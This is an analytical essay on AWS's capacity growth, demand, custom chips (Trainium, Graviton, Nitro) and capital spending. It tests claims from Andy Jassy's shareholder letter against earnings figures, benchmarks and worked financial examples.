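There are two good replies to this, and the first is that the customers for whom closeness to data matters have barely started using AI. On the July call, Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. AI laboratories, which buy enormous amounts of computing power, are at one end, along with a few very successful applications such as ChatGPT. Companies that use AI to save money, for instance by automating customer service, are at the other end. The middle is all the programs that companies already run their businesses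 on, most of which don't use AI much yet. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest part.

Where a bank keeps its records matters to the bank but has little bearing on a laboratory training a new model. If demand in the middle of the barbell grows as Jassy expects, AWS's existing customers could become the advantage he describes. His second reason is therefore a forecast about the next few years, and 2026 revenue can neither confirm nor refute it.

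The other reply is that capacity is short. Jassy said in February that every provider, including Amazon, would say it could grow faster with more supply. If buyers take capacity wherever they can find it, Google's growth may only mean that it had more chips ready.

This reply is harder to reconcile with another of Jassy's statements. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* reports that in October 2025 he said AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power in twelve months, more than any other cloud provider. If AWS added the most capacity and sold it all, it should also have added the most revenue. Google may have added capacity faster than AWS in 2026, or it may earn more from each gigawatt because it sells its own Gemini models as well as the machines they run on.

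### From a grid connection to a bill

Cloud companies often describe their capacity in watts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt, or a billion watts, can run about 670,000 AI chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling.

Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, which would need about 3.4 gigawatts at the rough figure of 1.5 kilowatts each. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, so Jassy's two statements are at least of the same order of magnitude.

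To earn money from any of this power, AWS first needs land and a supply of electricity, which means contracts with power producers and a connection to the grid. RBN Energy, an energy research firm, calls securing electricity a key challenge for companies building data centres. AWS then constructs the building, fits the electrical and cooling equipment, and installs the chips, servers and network. It can bill customers only once they start using the machines.

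On the July call, Jassy said that AWS starts spending on a data centre two years before it can put servers in, but typically buys the servers only a few months before they go into service. AWS can therefore cancel server purchases at short notice if demand weakens, but it has to decide on buildings long before it knows what demand will be.

The amount of computing capacity AWS can sell is limited by its scarcest input. If it had enough power for four gigawatts, buildings for three and chips for two, it could sell only two. The scarcest input changes over time. In October 2025 Jassy told analysts that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might later move to chips, according to The Stack. By July 2026 he was complaining about the price of memory, which pushed Amazon's planned capital expenditure for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion. According to Jassy, most of the increase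 pays for more expensive components and adds little capacity.

In October 2025, Jassy said AWS would add at least another gigawatt of power capacity by the end of that year, and explained that this capacity "consists of power, data center and chips", as quoted by Digital Commerce 360. "Power capacity" could otherwise mean as little as a signed electricity contract, but by his definition it counts only when the electricity, building and chips are all ready for customers to use.

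In the letter, Jassy says that AWS expects to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027. He doesn't give the total, but his earlier remarks imply a minimum. In October 2025 he said that AWS had twice the power capacity it had in 2022, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. AWS had therefore added half of its capacity since 2022. It had added 3.8 gigawatts in the previous twelve months alone, so the total was at least 7.6 gigawatts, allowing for rounding.

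Doubling that capacity in two years means adding at least 3.8 gigawatts a year, about the record pace of 2025. If AWS also added a lot in 2023 and 2024, the starting total was higher, and AWS will have to add capacity faster than it did in 2025. In July Jassy said AWS was still on track.

### Whether demand really went unserved

In the letter, Jassy says that capacity constraints "yield unserved demand". In July he added that AWS could not meet all its demand in 2026 and that he expected the same for 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. He is in a position to know, but he also benefits from saying it, because he can use a shortage to justify the heavy spending and excuse slower growth than the competition's.

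Jassy's one concrete example concerns Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and AWS refused because other customers needed it. Jassy doesn't name the two customers or say what they were willing to pay.

Customers pay nothing to make an enquiry like this, and those who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. If a company needs 1,000 servers and asks three cloud providers for 1,000 each, each provider honestly reports the request it received, and the apparent demand totals 3,000. Once supply improves, the company buys from one of them and two-thirds of that demand disappears.

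Graviton is also not an AI chip, so the anecdote is about demand for ordinary computing. That demand may still be connected to AI, since agents do much of their work on processors like it.

Signed contracts are much better evidence of demand than requests. On the July call, Jassy said that customers were taking most of the new AI capacity for terms of at least five years, and that they had already reserved most of what AWS would add in 2027 and quite a bit for 2028. A company that only wants to keep its options open is unlikely to sign for five years. However, customers could still run short of money later, and a few AI laboratories account for many of the contracts.

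AWS's profits also suggest that it doesn't have much unsold capacity. Idle machines lose value every year and earn nothing, so a large amount of unsold capacity would lower the operating margin. The margin rose from 32.9% to 39.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). About 1.3 points of that increase came from an accounting gain on energy contracts, but the margin would have risen without it.

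Between 2022 and October 2025 AWS doubled its power capacity, while its annual revenue run rate rose 65%, from about $80 billion to $132 billion. Revenue per gigawatt therefore fell by about a sixth, even though Jassy says that AWS earns money from new capacity as fast as it installs it. Perhaps AI chips use more electricity per dollar of revenue than ordinary servers, or customers took a while to fill the newest sites. In either case, AWS could be sold out and still earn less from each new gigawatt than it used to.

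Full data centres would not quite prove that AWS was turning business away, or show how much. Economists would look at the price, because a seller with far more demand than capacity can charge more and still sell out. If AWS raised its prices by 10% and still sold everything, there would be little doubt about the excess demand. Amazon could also publish how many signed orders it has had to postpone and for how long, without naming the customers.

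Failing that, one can check whether growth picked up as AWS opened new sites, as it should have if a shortage was holding AWS back, and it did. An analyst from Bank of America asked Jassy in July whether the new capacity explained the faster growth. He agreed that AWS was adding a lot of capacity, but said "there are a lot of other reasons why it's growing", and mentioned companies moving to the cloud and AI increasing demand for core services. That is a slightly odd answer from someone who says capacity is the constraint. Most likely, AI chips were in short supply while demand was rising for everything else.

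### Growth since the letter

AWS has grown faster in every quarter since Jassy wrote that it could.

| Quarter | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20% | $2.1 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $2.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $2.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | $4.6 billion |
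| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | $3.8 billion |

When Jassy published the letter, AWS's latest growth figure was 24%, which he called "a lot of absolute growth". Within three quarters AWS was growing at 39.3%, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Even if the reasons for this acceleration are mixed, it is the strongest evidence for his third claim. It is also not what a sceptic would have predicted in April, when one could reasonably have thought that "could be growing even faster" was an excuse.

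The last column shows that AWS added $4.6 billion between the first and second quarters, by far its largest increase until then, but only $3.8 billion between the second and third. Annual growth still rose because the third quarter of 2025 had been weaker.

In October Jassy forecast growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He was much less willing to commit himself in July 2025, when, according to Fortune, he avoided directly answering an analyst who asked whether growth might speed up later that year.

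The new forecast does not require AWS to grow much faster. Revenue rose by 8.9% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and four quarters at that pace would bring annual growth to just under 41%. The forecast also matches AWS's plan to double its capacity in two years, which requires expanding it by about 41% a year. If AWS keeps selling everything it builds at roughly the same revenue per gigawatt, its sales should grow at about that rate.

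The forecast is far more demanding in dollars. If AWS keeps up its current pace for the rest of 2026, it will finish the year with revenue of about $176 billion, some $47 billion more than in 2025. Growth of 40% would then mean adding about $70 billion in 2027 and nearly $100 billion in 2028. AWS would have to more than double its annual revenue increase in two years, while competitors seeking the same power, memory and chips would be trying to do something similar.

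Jassy also expects AWS to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. From a run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow by 40% a year to get there in five years, or by 18% a year, its growth rate in mid-2025, to get there in ten.

The plan to double capacity ends in December 2027, so it covers only the first of the two years in his forecast. To grow by another 40% in 2028 without earning more from each gigawatt, AWS would need to add at least six gigawatts that year, about 50% more than it added in 2025. Data centres take two years from the first spending to the first servers, so AWS must already be building many of the sites for that capacity.

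## Amazon's own chips and what they do to AWS's costs

The cost of the capacity AWS needs by 2028 depends heavily on what it pays for chips. Jassy's fourth claim is that Amazon's chips business is booming, "changes the economics for AWS" and will be bigger than most people expect. The effect on AWS's economics matters most to a shareholder worried about $200 billion of spending.

### What the three chips do

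Graviton is a general-purpose processor, which runs ordinary programs such as websites and databases. Amazon introduced it in 2018 as an alternative to Intel's processors. Trainium does the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models, and competes with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nitro handles networking and security, which frees a server's main processor for customers' work. Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that customers can choose Graviton or Trainium, but get Nitro with everything they rent from EC2, AWS's server-rental service. That includes servers that use Nvidia chips.

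A cloud company designs its own chips mainly to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin. Suppose a supplier charges $20,000 for an AI chip that costs $6,000 to manufacture. A cloud company with an equally good design pays the $6,000 plus a share of the development cost. If the design and its software cost $2 billion, that share is $20,000 per chip for a company that needs 100,000 chips, so it would do better to buy from the supplier. The share falls to $1,000 per chip for a company that needs two million. Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February, according to Amazon (2026), so it's large enough for designing its own chips to make sense.

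The other reason is that Amazon can design its chips for servers and main users it already knows, whereas Nvidia designs for many different buyers. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote that Trainium2 "lags Nvidia's systems in many ways" but has more memory bandwidth for its cost, meaning it can move data in and out of memory faster for the money. This suited Anthropic, which was heavily involved in the design and planned to do a lot of reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

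Bandwidth matters because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. The chip can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A chip with slower arithmetic can therefore be a good choice for generating answers, and reinforcement learning involves generating many of them.

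On 1 December Amazon took this idea further with Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that has very fast memory built in. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the second chip generates the answer. Dotson reports that Ergo, a new Amazon model, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. So far only a limited number of customers can use it.

### What "30% better" means

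Jassy writes that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, meaning that customers get about 30% more work for each dollar. A job that costs $1 million on GPUs would therefore cost about $769,000 on Trainium2 ($1 million divided by 1.3), a saving of about 23%.

The letter's other figures are in the table. All are Amazon's own, and Jassy doesn't say which GPUs or tasks he is comparing.

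| Chip | Price-performance, according to the letter | Demand, according to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | About 30% better than comparable GPUs | Largely sold out |
| Trainium3 | 30–40% better than Trainium2 | Nearly fully subscribed |
| Trainium4 | No figure | A significant part already reserved, about 18 months before broad availability |
| Graviton | Up to 40% better than x86 processors, the kind Intel makes | 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers use it |

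Multiplying the Trainium2 and Trainium3 figures gives Trainium3 1.69 to 1.82 times the work per dollar of those GPUs, which would cut the cost of the $1 million job to between $549,000 and $592,000. But those are the GPUs that Trainium2 was compared with, and Nvidia has released faster ones since.

The Graviton figure is a best case. In July, Amazon changed it to "up to 30 to 40%", which is hard to interpret because it gives two maximums.

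Amazon has published speed targets for Trainium4 but no price, so it isn't yet clear how much cheaper the chip will make AI work. In February Amazon expected the chip to have six times the computing power of Trainium3 (at FP4, a low-precision format for numbers) and four times the memory bandwidth. By December those targets had risen to ten times and five times (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*), and Amazon expected the first servers in the second half of 2027. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, as it often is when a model generates text, the gain will be closer to five times than to ten.

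More generally, these figures depend on prices that Amazon sets. AWS rents out both Trainium and the Nvidia servers in its cloud, so it could improve Trainium's relative price-performance by charging less for Trainium or more for Nvidia. The 30% figure is useful to customers comparing bills, but investors can't infer from it what either chip costs Amazon.

Rents can also go up. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that short-term use of the previous generation of Trainium cost more than it had in the first half of the year. This is good evidence that demand exceeds supply, and much better evidence than an anecdote about two customers who wanted all the Graviton capacity. The older chips had also become worse value for short-term renters.

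### Tests by outsiders

Until recently there was little independent evidence on whether Trainium was cheaper to use than Nvidia's chips. In late November, SemiAnalysis published results for Trainium3 on AgentX, a benchmark that replays real sessions with a coding agent. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that the first dataset came from 393 sessions that users shared. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, because an agent reads a long history before writing a short next step.

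Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 system, but the size of its advantage depends on which result is used. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) also gives a lead of just 4%.

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) compares the chips on total cost of ownership, the cost of owning and running a machine. These costs are more relevant to Jassy's argument than the dollar figures in his letter, and using them avoids the problem that AWS sets both rental prices. The paper finds Trainium3 and Google's chips "trading blows or even winning" against the GB300, and attributes Trainium3's result partly to its design and partly to Amazon's very cheap supply chain. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), from the same firm, concludes that Amazon "has finally proven itself".

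The Trainium3 results call for more caution because Amazon submitted them itself and Faisal describes them as a preview. Nvidia's system also produced its first token sooner. A short wait hardly matters for one question to a chatbot, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests one after another waits for a first token every time. Trainium3SR doesn't obviously fix this, because its extra chip speeds up the generation of tokens after the first.

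The test's biggest omission is Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, which AWS started renting out on 1 December. Haranas reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said Vera Rubin has two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300 servers. If that held on AgentX, Vera Rubin would match Trainium3's best result even if it cost about 10% more to own than the GB300. Where Trainium3's lead is smaller, Nvidia could charge a lot more and Vera Rubin would still beat Trainium3. Trainium4 will presumably change the comparison again in 2027. A lead over last year's Nvidia chip is worth something to Amazon because AWS will run that chip for years, but it isn't a lasting advantage.

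Trainium has done worse in training. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains that a model's design changes slowly once it is in use, so engineers have time to tune the software for it. Researchers developing a model try many designs and need software that can handle all of them, and Trainium's fell short. SemiAnalysis's engineers spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3 this autumn and liked it, but they ran into a couple of bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity" of Nvidia's.

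Amazon has responded by making Trainium work with PyTorch, the toolkit most AI developers already use. Jassy said in October that developers could now run their existing PyTorch code on Trainium without rewriting any of it. Chen and Patel agree that Amazon has removed much of the awkward special code Trainium used to need, but the bugs they found suggest that moving code to Trainium isn't always smooth.

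### Is Graviton a good precedent?

Jassy's main reason for expecting Trainium to succeed is that Graviton did. "We've seen this movie before," he writes. Virtually everything in the cloud ran on Intel chips until Amazon invented Graviton, and now nearly all of AWS's largest customers use it. He says that virtually all AI has so far run on Nvidia chips and that "the same story arc is unfolding". (He leaves out Google, which has run its own AI on its own chips, called TPUs, for years.)

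Graviton's success shows that Amazon can design a good chip and persuade customers to try it. But the 98% figure is a share of customers, so it doesn't measure how much of their computing has moved to Graviton. A company that runs a large minority of its programs on Graviton and the rest on Intel chips would count the same as one that had switched completely.

The software is also very different. Moving a website from Intel to Graviton is often easy. Programs in languages such as Python and Java run on a layer of software that deals with the processor, and for many others the developer only has to recompile the code, which translates it for the new chip. But much of an AI chip's speed comes from low-level routines that programmers have written for that particular design. They have been writing these routines for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for nearly twenty years.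 *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) describes this software and its large community of developers as Nvidia's historical protection against competitors.

The obstacle is smaller for Amazon than it sounds, partly because many customers never have to program a Trainium chip. A bank that uses a model through Bedrock sends text and gets text back, and AWS chooses the chip, which for most Bedrock inference is already Trainium. AWS can also improve the software for all customers at once. Olsavsky said on the April call that AWS had made Trainium2 process four times as many tokens during 2025 (MarketBeat).

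A few AI laboratories also buy an enormous share of the world's AI computing. If Anthropic needs a hundred engineers to rewrite its software for Trainium, the cost is tiny compared with its spending on chips. A start-up with five engineers might not be able to do such a rewrite at all. Trainium could therefore be expected to win a handful of huge customers first, and it did. In October 2025 its large-scale use was still limited to a few very large customers, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call. By the following April, Amazon (2026) had announced that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity and Anthropic up to five. Amazon's July list of Trainium customers also includes Uber, Pinterest and nine start-ups.

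Trainium has grown much faster than Graviton did, but through a few customers who had a hard decision to make, whereas Graviton spread through many who found the decision easy. This makes Trainium's revenue less secure, because a lab that can rewrite its software for Amazon's chips can also rewrite it for another company's. Google sells TPUs to outside customers, and Shan and colleagues name Anthropic and OpenAI among the buyers. Rewriting software is also getting easier. Chen and Patel say that AI coding agents are helping Amazon's own team make rapid progress, and the same kind of agent should help smaller customers move their code. If it does, Nvidia's software will do less to keep customers on its chips, and Amazon's software won't keep them on Trainium either.

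### How much Nvidia hardware AWS still buys

Amazon is a large customer of Nvidia as well as a competitor. Jassy writes in the letter that AWS will always have customers who want Nvidia's chips and will remain the best place to run them. In December, Garman said AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over the next two years. Trainium4 will work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, according to The Next Web (2026).

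Jassy said in April that most of the AI chips Amazon was bringing in were Trainium. His October figure of one AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, allows a rough check. Garman's plan works out to one million Nvidia chips a year, or 44% of that total, so Jassy's statement is plausible by number of chips.

Chip counts overstate Trainium's share of AWS's computing power, though, because each Trainium3 has about half the computing speed of the Nvidia chip in the GB300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Amazon compensates by putting 144 of them in one system, twice as many chips as Nvidia does. If AWS adds 1.25 million Trainium chips a year at half the speed and one million from Nvidia, Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the new computing power, and probably a larger share of the cost. AWS will presumably install Trainium chips faster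 in 2027 and 2028, which would lower Nvidia's share, but newer Nvidia chips would raise it. Either way, AWS is far from replacing Nvidia as a supplier.

### How big the chips business is

In February Amazon reported that Trainium and Graviton together had a revenue run rate of over $10 billion. The April letter put the chips business at over $20 billion, but that figure also includes Nitro, so the two figures don't show that the business doubled in two months.

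Jassy said on the April call that the chips business had grown by nearly 40% in the first quarter. That is very fast, but well short of the doubling suggested by Amazon's published run rates, which rose from "over $10 billion" in February to "over $20 billion". A business with a run rate of $20 billion after growing 40% had a run rate of about $14 billion a quarter earlier. If the February figure was close to $10 billion, adding Nitro accounts for about $4 billion of the apparent increase and real growth for about $6 billion. Amazon may instead have been rounding down from nearly $14 billion in February, in which case adding Nitro made little difference. The published figures fit either explanation because both are lower bounds.

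The letter doesn't explain how Amazon calculates revenue from Nitro. Customers can't rent a Nitro card on its own, so Amazon must be assigning it part of what they pay for a server. The other two chips raise a similar question, since the rent for a Trainium server also covers memory, electricity and a building. If Amazon counts the whole rent, the figure includes a lot besides chips.

The run rate passed $25 billion in July. Growth appears to have slowed to 25% in the second quarter, based on lower bounds of $20 billion and $25 billion, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 50% if Amazon rounds down to the nearest $5 billion. Jassy gave no new run rate in October, although he said the business was still growing by more than 100% a year. In December, 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) still reported over $25 billion.

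AWS's AI revenue passed the same $25 billion mark in July, but adding it to the chips revenue would presumably count rent from Trainium twice. Rent from Nvidia chips counts only as AI revenue, and most of what customers pay for Graviton probably counts only as chips revenue.

### Where the $50 billion comes from

Jassy writes that the $20 billion is "somewhat understated". He estimates that if the chips business were a separate company that sold this year's chips to AWS and others, its run rate would be "~$50 billion". The Next Web quotes him as writing that a standalone company's chips "would be generating over $50 billion", but those words aren't in the letter.

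The difference between $20 billion and $50 billion comes from renting chips instead of selling them. Suppose Amazon makes one million chips in a year and could sell each for $10,000. Selling them all would bring in $10 billion that year. If Amazon instead rents them out for $4,000 a year each over five years, its revenue run rate is $4 billion when all the chips are running, even though each chip will eventually bring in $20,000.

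A rental business can also look larger than one that sells its chips. If Amazon keeps making one million chips a year, after five years it has five million chips on rent and a run rate of $20 billion, twice what it would get from selling each year's production, though the rent also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff. Jassy's sales figure is so much higher than his rental figure because Amazon has increased production very quickly, and most of the chips haven't been rented out for long. The $50 billion is a reasonable way to show that growth.

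The $50 billion figure is much weaker as a measure of what the business is worth. Most of the hypothetical sales would be to AWS, and payments between parts of Amazon don't make the company richer. Jassy also had to assume a price, because Amazon has never sold these chips. He said in April that, as best as Amazon could tell, it had one of the world's three largest data-centre chip businesses. That ranking seems to depend on the $50 billion, because it would be odd to compare Amazon's rental income with other companies' sales.

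### What the chips could save

Jassy expects Trainium "at scale" to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" and improve the operating margin by several hundred basis points "versus relying on others' chips for inference". He is comparing Trainium with buying chips elsewhere, so he isn't promising that AWS's reported margin will rise.

To see how both savings could arise, suppose AWS builds an inference site that needs $200 million of Nvidia chips and $100 million of other equipment and buildings. Customers pay $100 million a year to use it. The chips last five years, so they cost $40 million a year in depreciation, and everything else costs $30 million a year. The site's operating income is $30 million a year.

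Now suppose AWS can do the same work with Trainium chips that cost it $100 million. It gives customers 30% better price-performance, so they pay $77 million for that work.

| | Nvidia chips | Trainium chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on the site | $300 million | $200 million |
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $77 million |
| Annual depreciation of chips | $40 million | $20 million |
| Other annual costs | $30 million | $30 million |
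| Annual operating income | $30 million | $27 million |
| Operating margin | 30% | 35% |
| Operating income as a share of capital | 10% | 13.5% |

In this example AWS saves a third of the capital, and its margin rises by about 500 basis points. But it earns slightly less money from the site, because it passes on more than the annual saving to customers. AWS comes out ahead only because it has $100 million left to invest elsewhere. If it had cut prices by less, it would have made more money, but customers would have had less reason to put up with unfamiliar software. Amazon can't use the same dollar of savings both to lower prices and to raise profit, although Jassy promises some of each in the letter.

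Jassy said in October that customers had saved over $2 billion in the third quarter by using Amazon's chips. At a run rate of $25 billion, customers pay $6.25 billion a quarter, so without Amazon's chips they would have paid about $8.25 billion, or 32% more. That is close to the 30% price-performance advantage Amazon already claims, so Amazon may have calculated the savings by applying that percentage to its revenue. If it did, the $2 billion isn't new evidence of the advantage.

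Jassy's two predictions are at least consistent with each other. "Tens of billions" means at least $20 billion. If AWS saved that much each year on chips with a five-year life, its annual depreciation would be $4 billion lower after one year and $8 billion lower after two. At AWS's current run rate of $184 billion, the $8 billion would add more than 400 basis points to its margin if it passed none of the savings on to customers. Jassy doesn't say in the letter which revenue he had in mind, and if he meant the margin on inference alone, the benefit would be far smaller. Inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Millward, so its run rate is at least $12.5 billion, and 300 basis points of that is only about $400 million a year.

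The size of the capex saving is also plausible. If this year's chips would sell for $50 billion, Amazon would save $20 billion by making them for $30 billion. Xie and colleagues say that Amazon's competitors charge "huge markups", so its costs could well be lower than $30 billion. But the $50 billion includes Graviton and Nitro, and Jassy attributes the saving to Trainium alone, so AWS probably needs to install more Trainium chips than it does now to save that much.

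Electricity could undo part of the advantage. The example assumes that a Trainium site does the same work with the same power. If it needed 30% more, AWS would pay a larger electricity bill and use up grid connections that could have served other customers. When power is the scarcest input, AWS should care about how much it earns from each gigawatt, and a cheap chip that uses a lot of power can be a poor choice. Garman said that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, which would help a great deal. Amazon hasn't published a comparison of what AWS earns per gigawatt from Trainium and from Nvidia's chips.

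### From renting chips to selling them

In the letter, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. Three weeks later he told analysts there was "a good chance" of it within a couple of years. By October he was saying that Amazon intended to start selling Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, points out that Amazon did not state the terms, and that they may matter more than the date.

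Amazon had already made this easier in December 2025 by moving Annapurna, its chip design group, into a separate organisation that reports to Jassy instead of the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues say Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account, and they think Amazon could make a strong case for selling Graviton as well as Trainium.

AWS says it can't meet demand, and Jassy acknowledged in April that Amazon would have to decide how many chips to keep for existing customers and how many to sell. Whether selling makes sense depends on what AWS is short of. If it is short of chips, it gives up years of rent on each one it sells in return for a single payment. If it has chips but no power or buildings to put them in, a customer with its own data centre can use them straight away, and Amazon gets paid at once without having to build anything.

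Amazon would also risk losing sales of storage, databases and ordinary computing, because a company with Trainium racks in its own building can buy those from any provider. The company would need Amazon's help to run the racks, and its engineers would have to handle the software themselves, unlike Bedrock's customers.

Google has shown that other companies will buy a cloud provider's chips. Shan and colleagues list Oracle and Meta as TPU customers alongside the two AI laboratories. Amazon will enter this market later than Nvidia and with less mature software, so it will probably have to charge much less. The price it gets will be the first real check on the $50 billion figure.

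## Why spending comes before cash, and whether the returns are good

If Amazon sells a rack of Trainium chips, the buyer pays straight away, but if AWS puts the rack in its own data centre and rents it out, Amazon takes years to earn back the cost. Jassy's fifth claim in the letter is that this delay explains Amazon's weak cash flow. He writes that "the faster AWS grows, the more short-term capex we'll spend."

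That is true of almost any business that buys equipment and rents it out. It's much harder to show that the returns will be good once the money comes in, which Jassy has to do to support his "yes" on margins and return on invested capital.

### When the money goes out and comes back

Jassy writes that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. Suppose that for a $10 billion site, AWS spends $4 billion on the land and building 24 months before billing starts and $6 billion on chips and servers six months before. On average, it would spend each dollar about 13 months before the site brings in any revenue.

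Jassy says data centres last 30 years or more, while chips, servers and networking gear last five to six. He doesn't mention the heavy equipment that supports Amazon's data centres and warehouses, which the company's accounts expect to last ten to thirteen years. Over 30 years, a data centre therefore needs five or six sets of chips and at least one replacement of its heavy equipment. The building's long life is valuable only if AWS still wants to replace the equipment inside.

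Amazon calculates free cash flow as follows:

Free cash flow = cash from operations − (purchases of property and equipment − proceeds from equipment sales and incentives)

When AWS grows quickly, the bills for this year's large purchases arrive alongside the income from the much smaller purchases of earlier years.

### A profitable business that runs out of cash

An invented company shows how large this effect can be. Each $10 billion it spends brings in $3.5 billion a year after running costs for the next five years, or $17.5 billion in all, so every purchase is clearly profitable. The company spends $10 billion in its first year, raises its spending by 60% a year for three years and then holds it steady.

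| Year | Spending | Cash from earlier spending | Free cash flow | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | 0 | −$10.0 billion | −$10.0 billion |
| 2 | $16.0 billion | $3.5 billion | −$12.5 billion | −$22.5 billion |
| 3 | $25.6 billion | $9.1 billion | −$16.5 billion | −$39.0 billion |
| 4 | $41.0 billion | $18.1 billion | −$22.9 billion | −$61.9 billion |
| 5 | $41.0 billion | $32.4 billion | −$8.6 billion | −$70.5 billion |
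| 6 | $41.0 billion | $46.7 billion | +$5.8 billion | −$64.7 billion |

Free cash flow gets worse for four years, although nothing is wrong with the business. Free cash flow improves as soon as spending stops growing, and it turns positive in year six. Cumulative free cash flow doesn't turn positive until year nine.

Jassy says the free cash flow on AWS's investments is cumulatively attractive "a couple years after being in service". In the example, each purchase pays for itself a little under three years after it starts earning, so his timing is plausible. But he is describing individual investments, and the company as a whole takes much longer to recover its money because it keeps making new ones.

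Each purchase in the example earns the equivalent of about 22% a year, compounded. If the company increased its spending by the same percentage every year, its free cash flow would stay negative if that percentage was above 22% and would be positive if it was below.

Amazon's capital spending grew 65% in 2025, and its current plan for 2026 implies another 71%. Data centres can't plausibly earn returns that high, so AWS would be consuming cash now whether its investments were excellent or merely decent. Jassy is right that negative free cash flow doesn't show that the spending is a mistake, but whether it is wise has to be judged on other evidence.

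### If the equipment lasts three years

Now suppose the same equipment earns $3.5 billion a year for only three years. Each $10 billion spent brings in $10.5 billion, which barely covers the cost.

One simple measure of return is annual profit divided by average book value. Book value is the part of the purchase price that the company has not yet charged as depreciation. In both cases it falls steadily from $10 billion to zero, so it averages $5 billion.

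| | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Total cash from $10 billion | $17.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Annual cash | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Annual depreciation | $2.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Annual profit before tax | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Return on average book value | 30% | About 3% |

The good business and the bad one have the same free cash flow for the first four years. Their cash flows diverge in year five, when the bad business's equipment from the first year stops earning money. If the bad business's managers also expect their equipment to last five years, they will report the same profits as the good business during those four years.

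AWS is in a similar position. Its AI spending began rising steeply in 2024, so most of its AI chips are less than three years old. Cash flow and profit up to October 2026 can show whether customers want the chips now, but they show little about what the chips will earn in their fourth and fifth years, when most of the profit in the example arrives.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

Companies have to estimate how long their equipment will last. Amazon raised its estimate for servers from three years to four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. Each extension spread the same cost over more years, which raised profit straight away but didn't change how much cash Amazon had. The 2024 extension added about $3 billion to operating income that year.

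In January 2025 Amazon partly reversed course, cutting the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. It cited the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, mostly at AWS. On the same day Amazon raised the upper end of its estimate for heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen, which lowers annual depreciation.

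Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, attacked these estimates on X in November 2025. He wrote that stretching useful lives to boost earnings was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, so big cloud companies buying so many of them had no justification for assuming longer lives. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

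Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told CNBC that when a contract ended for a batch of chips with a three-year-old design, another customer rented them at 95% of the original price.

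Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable, and he is right about the principle. Even if a chip still works, its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when its owner could make more by using its power supply for a newer chip.

Rents can also fall long before a chip reaches the end of its life. Jassy writes that Trainium3 offers 30–40% better price-performance than Trainium2, which came out about a year earlier. If price-performance improved by 35% every year and competition forced AWS to pass all of that on to customers, the rent for an existing chip would fall by 26% a year, because customers could get the same work done for that much less on a new one.

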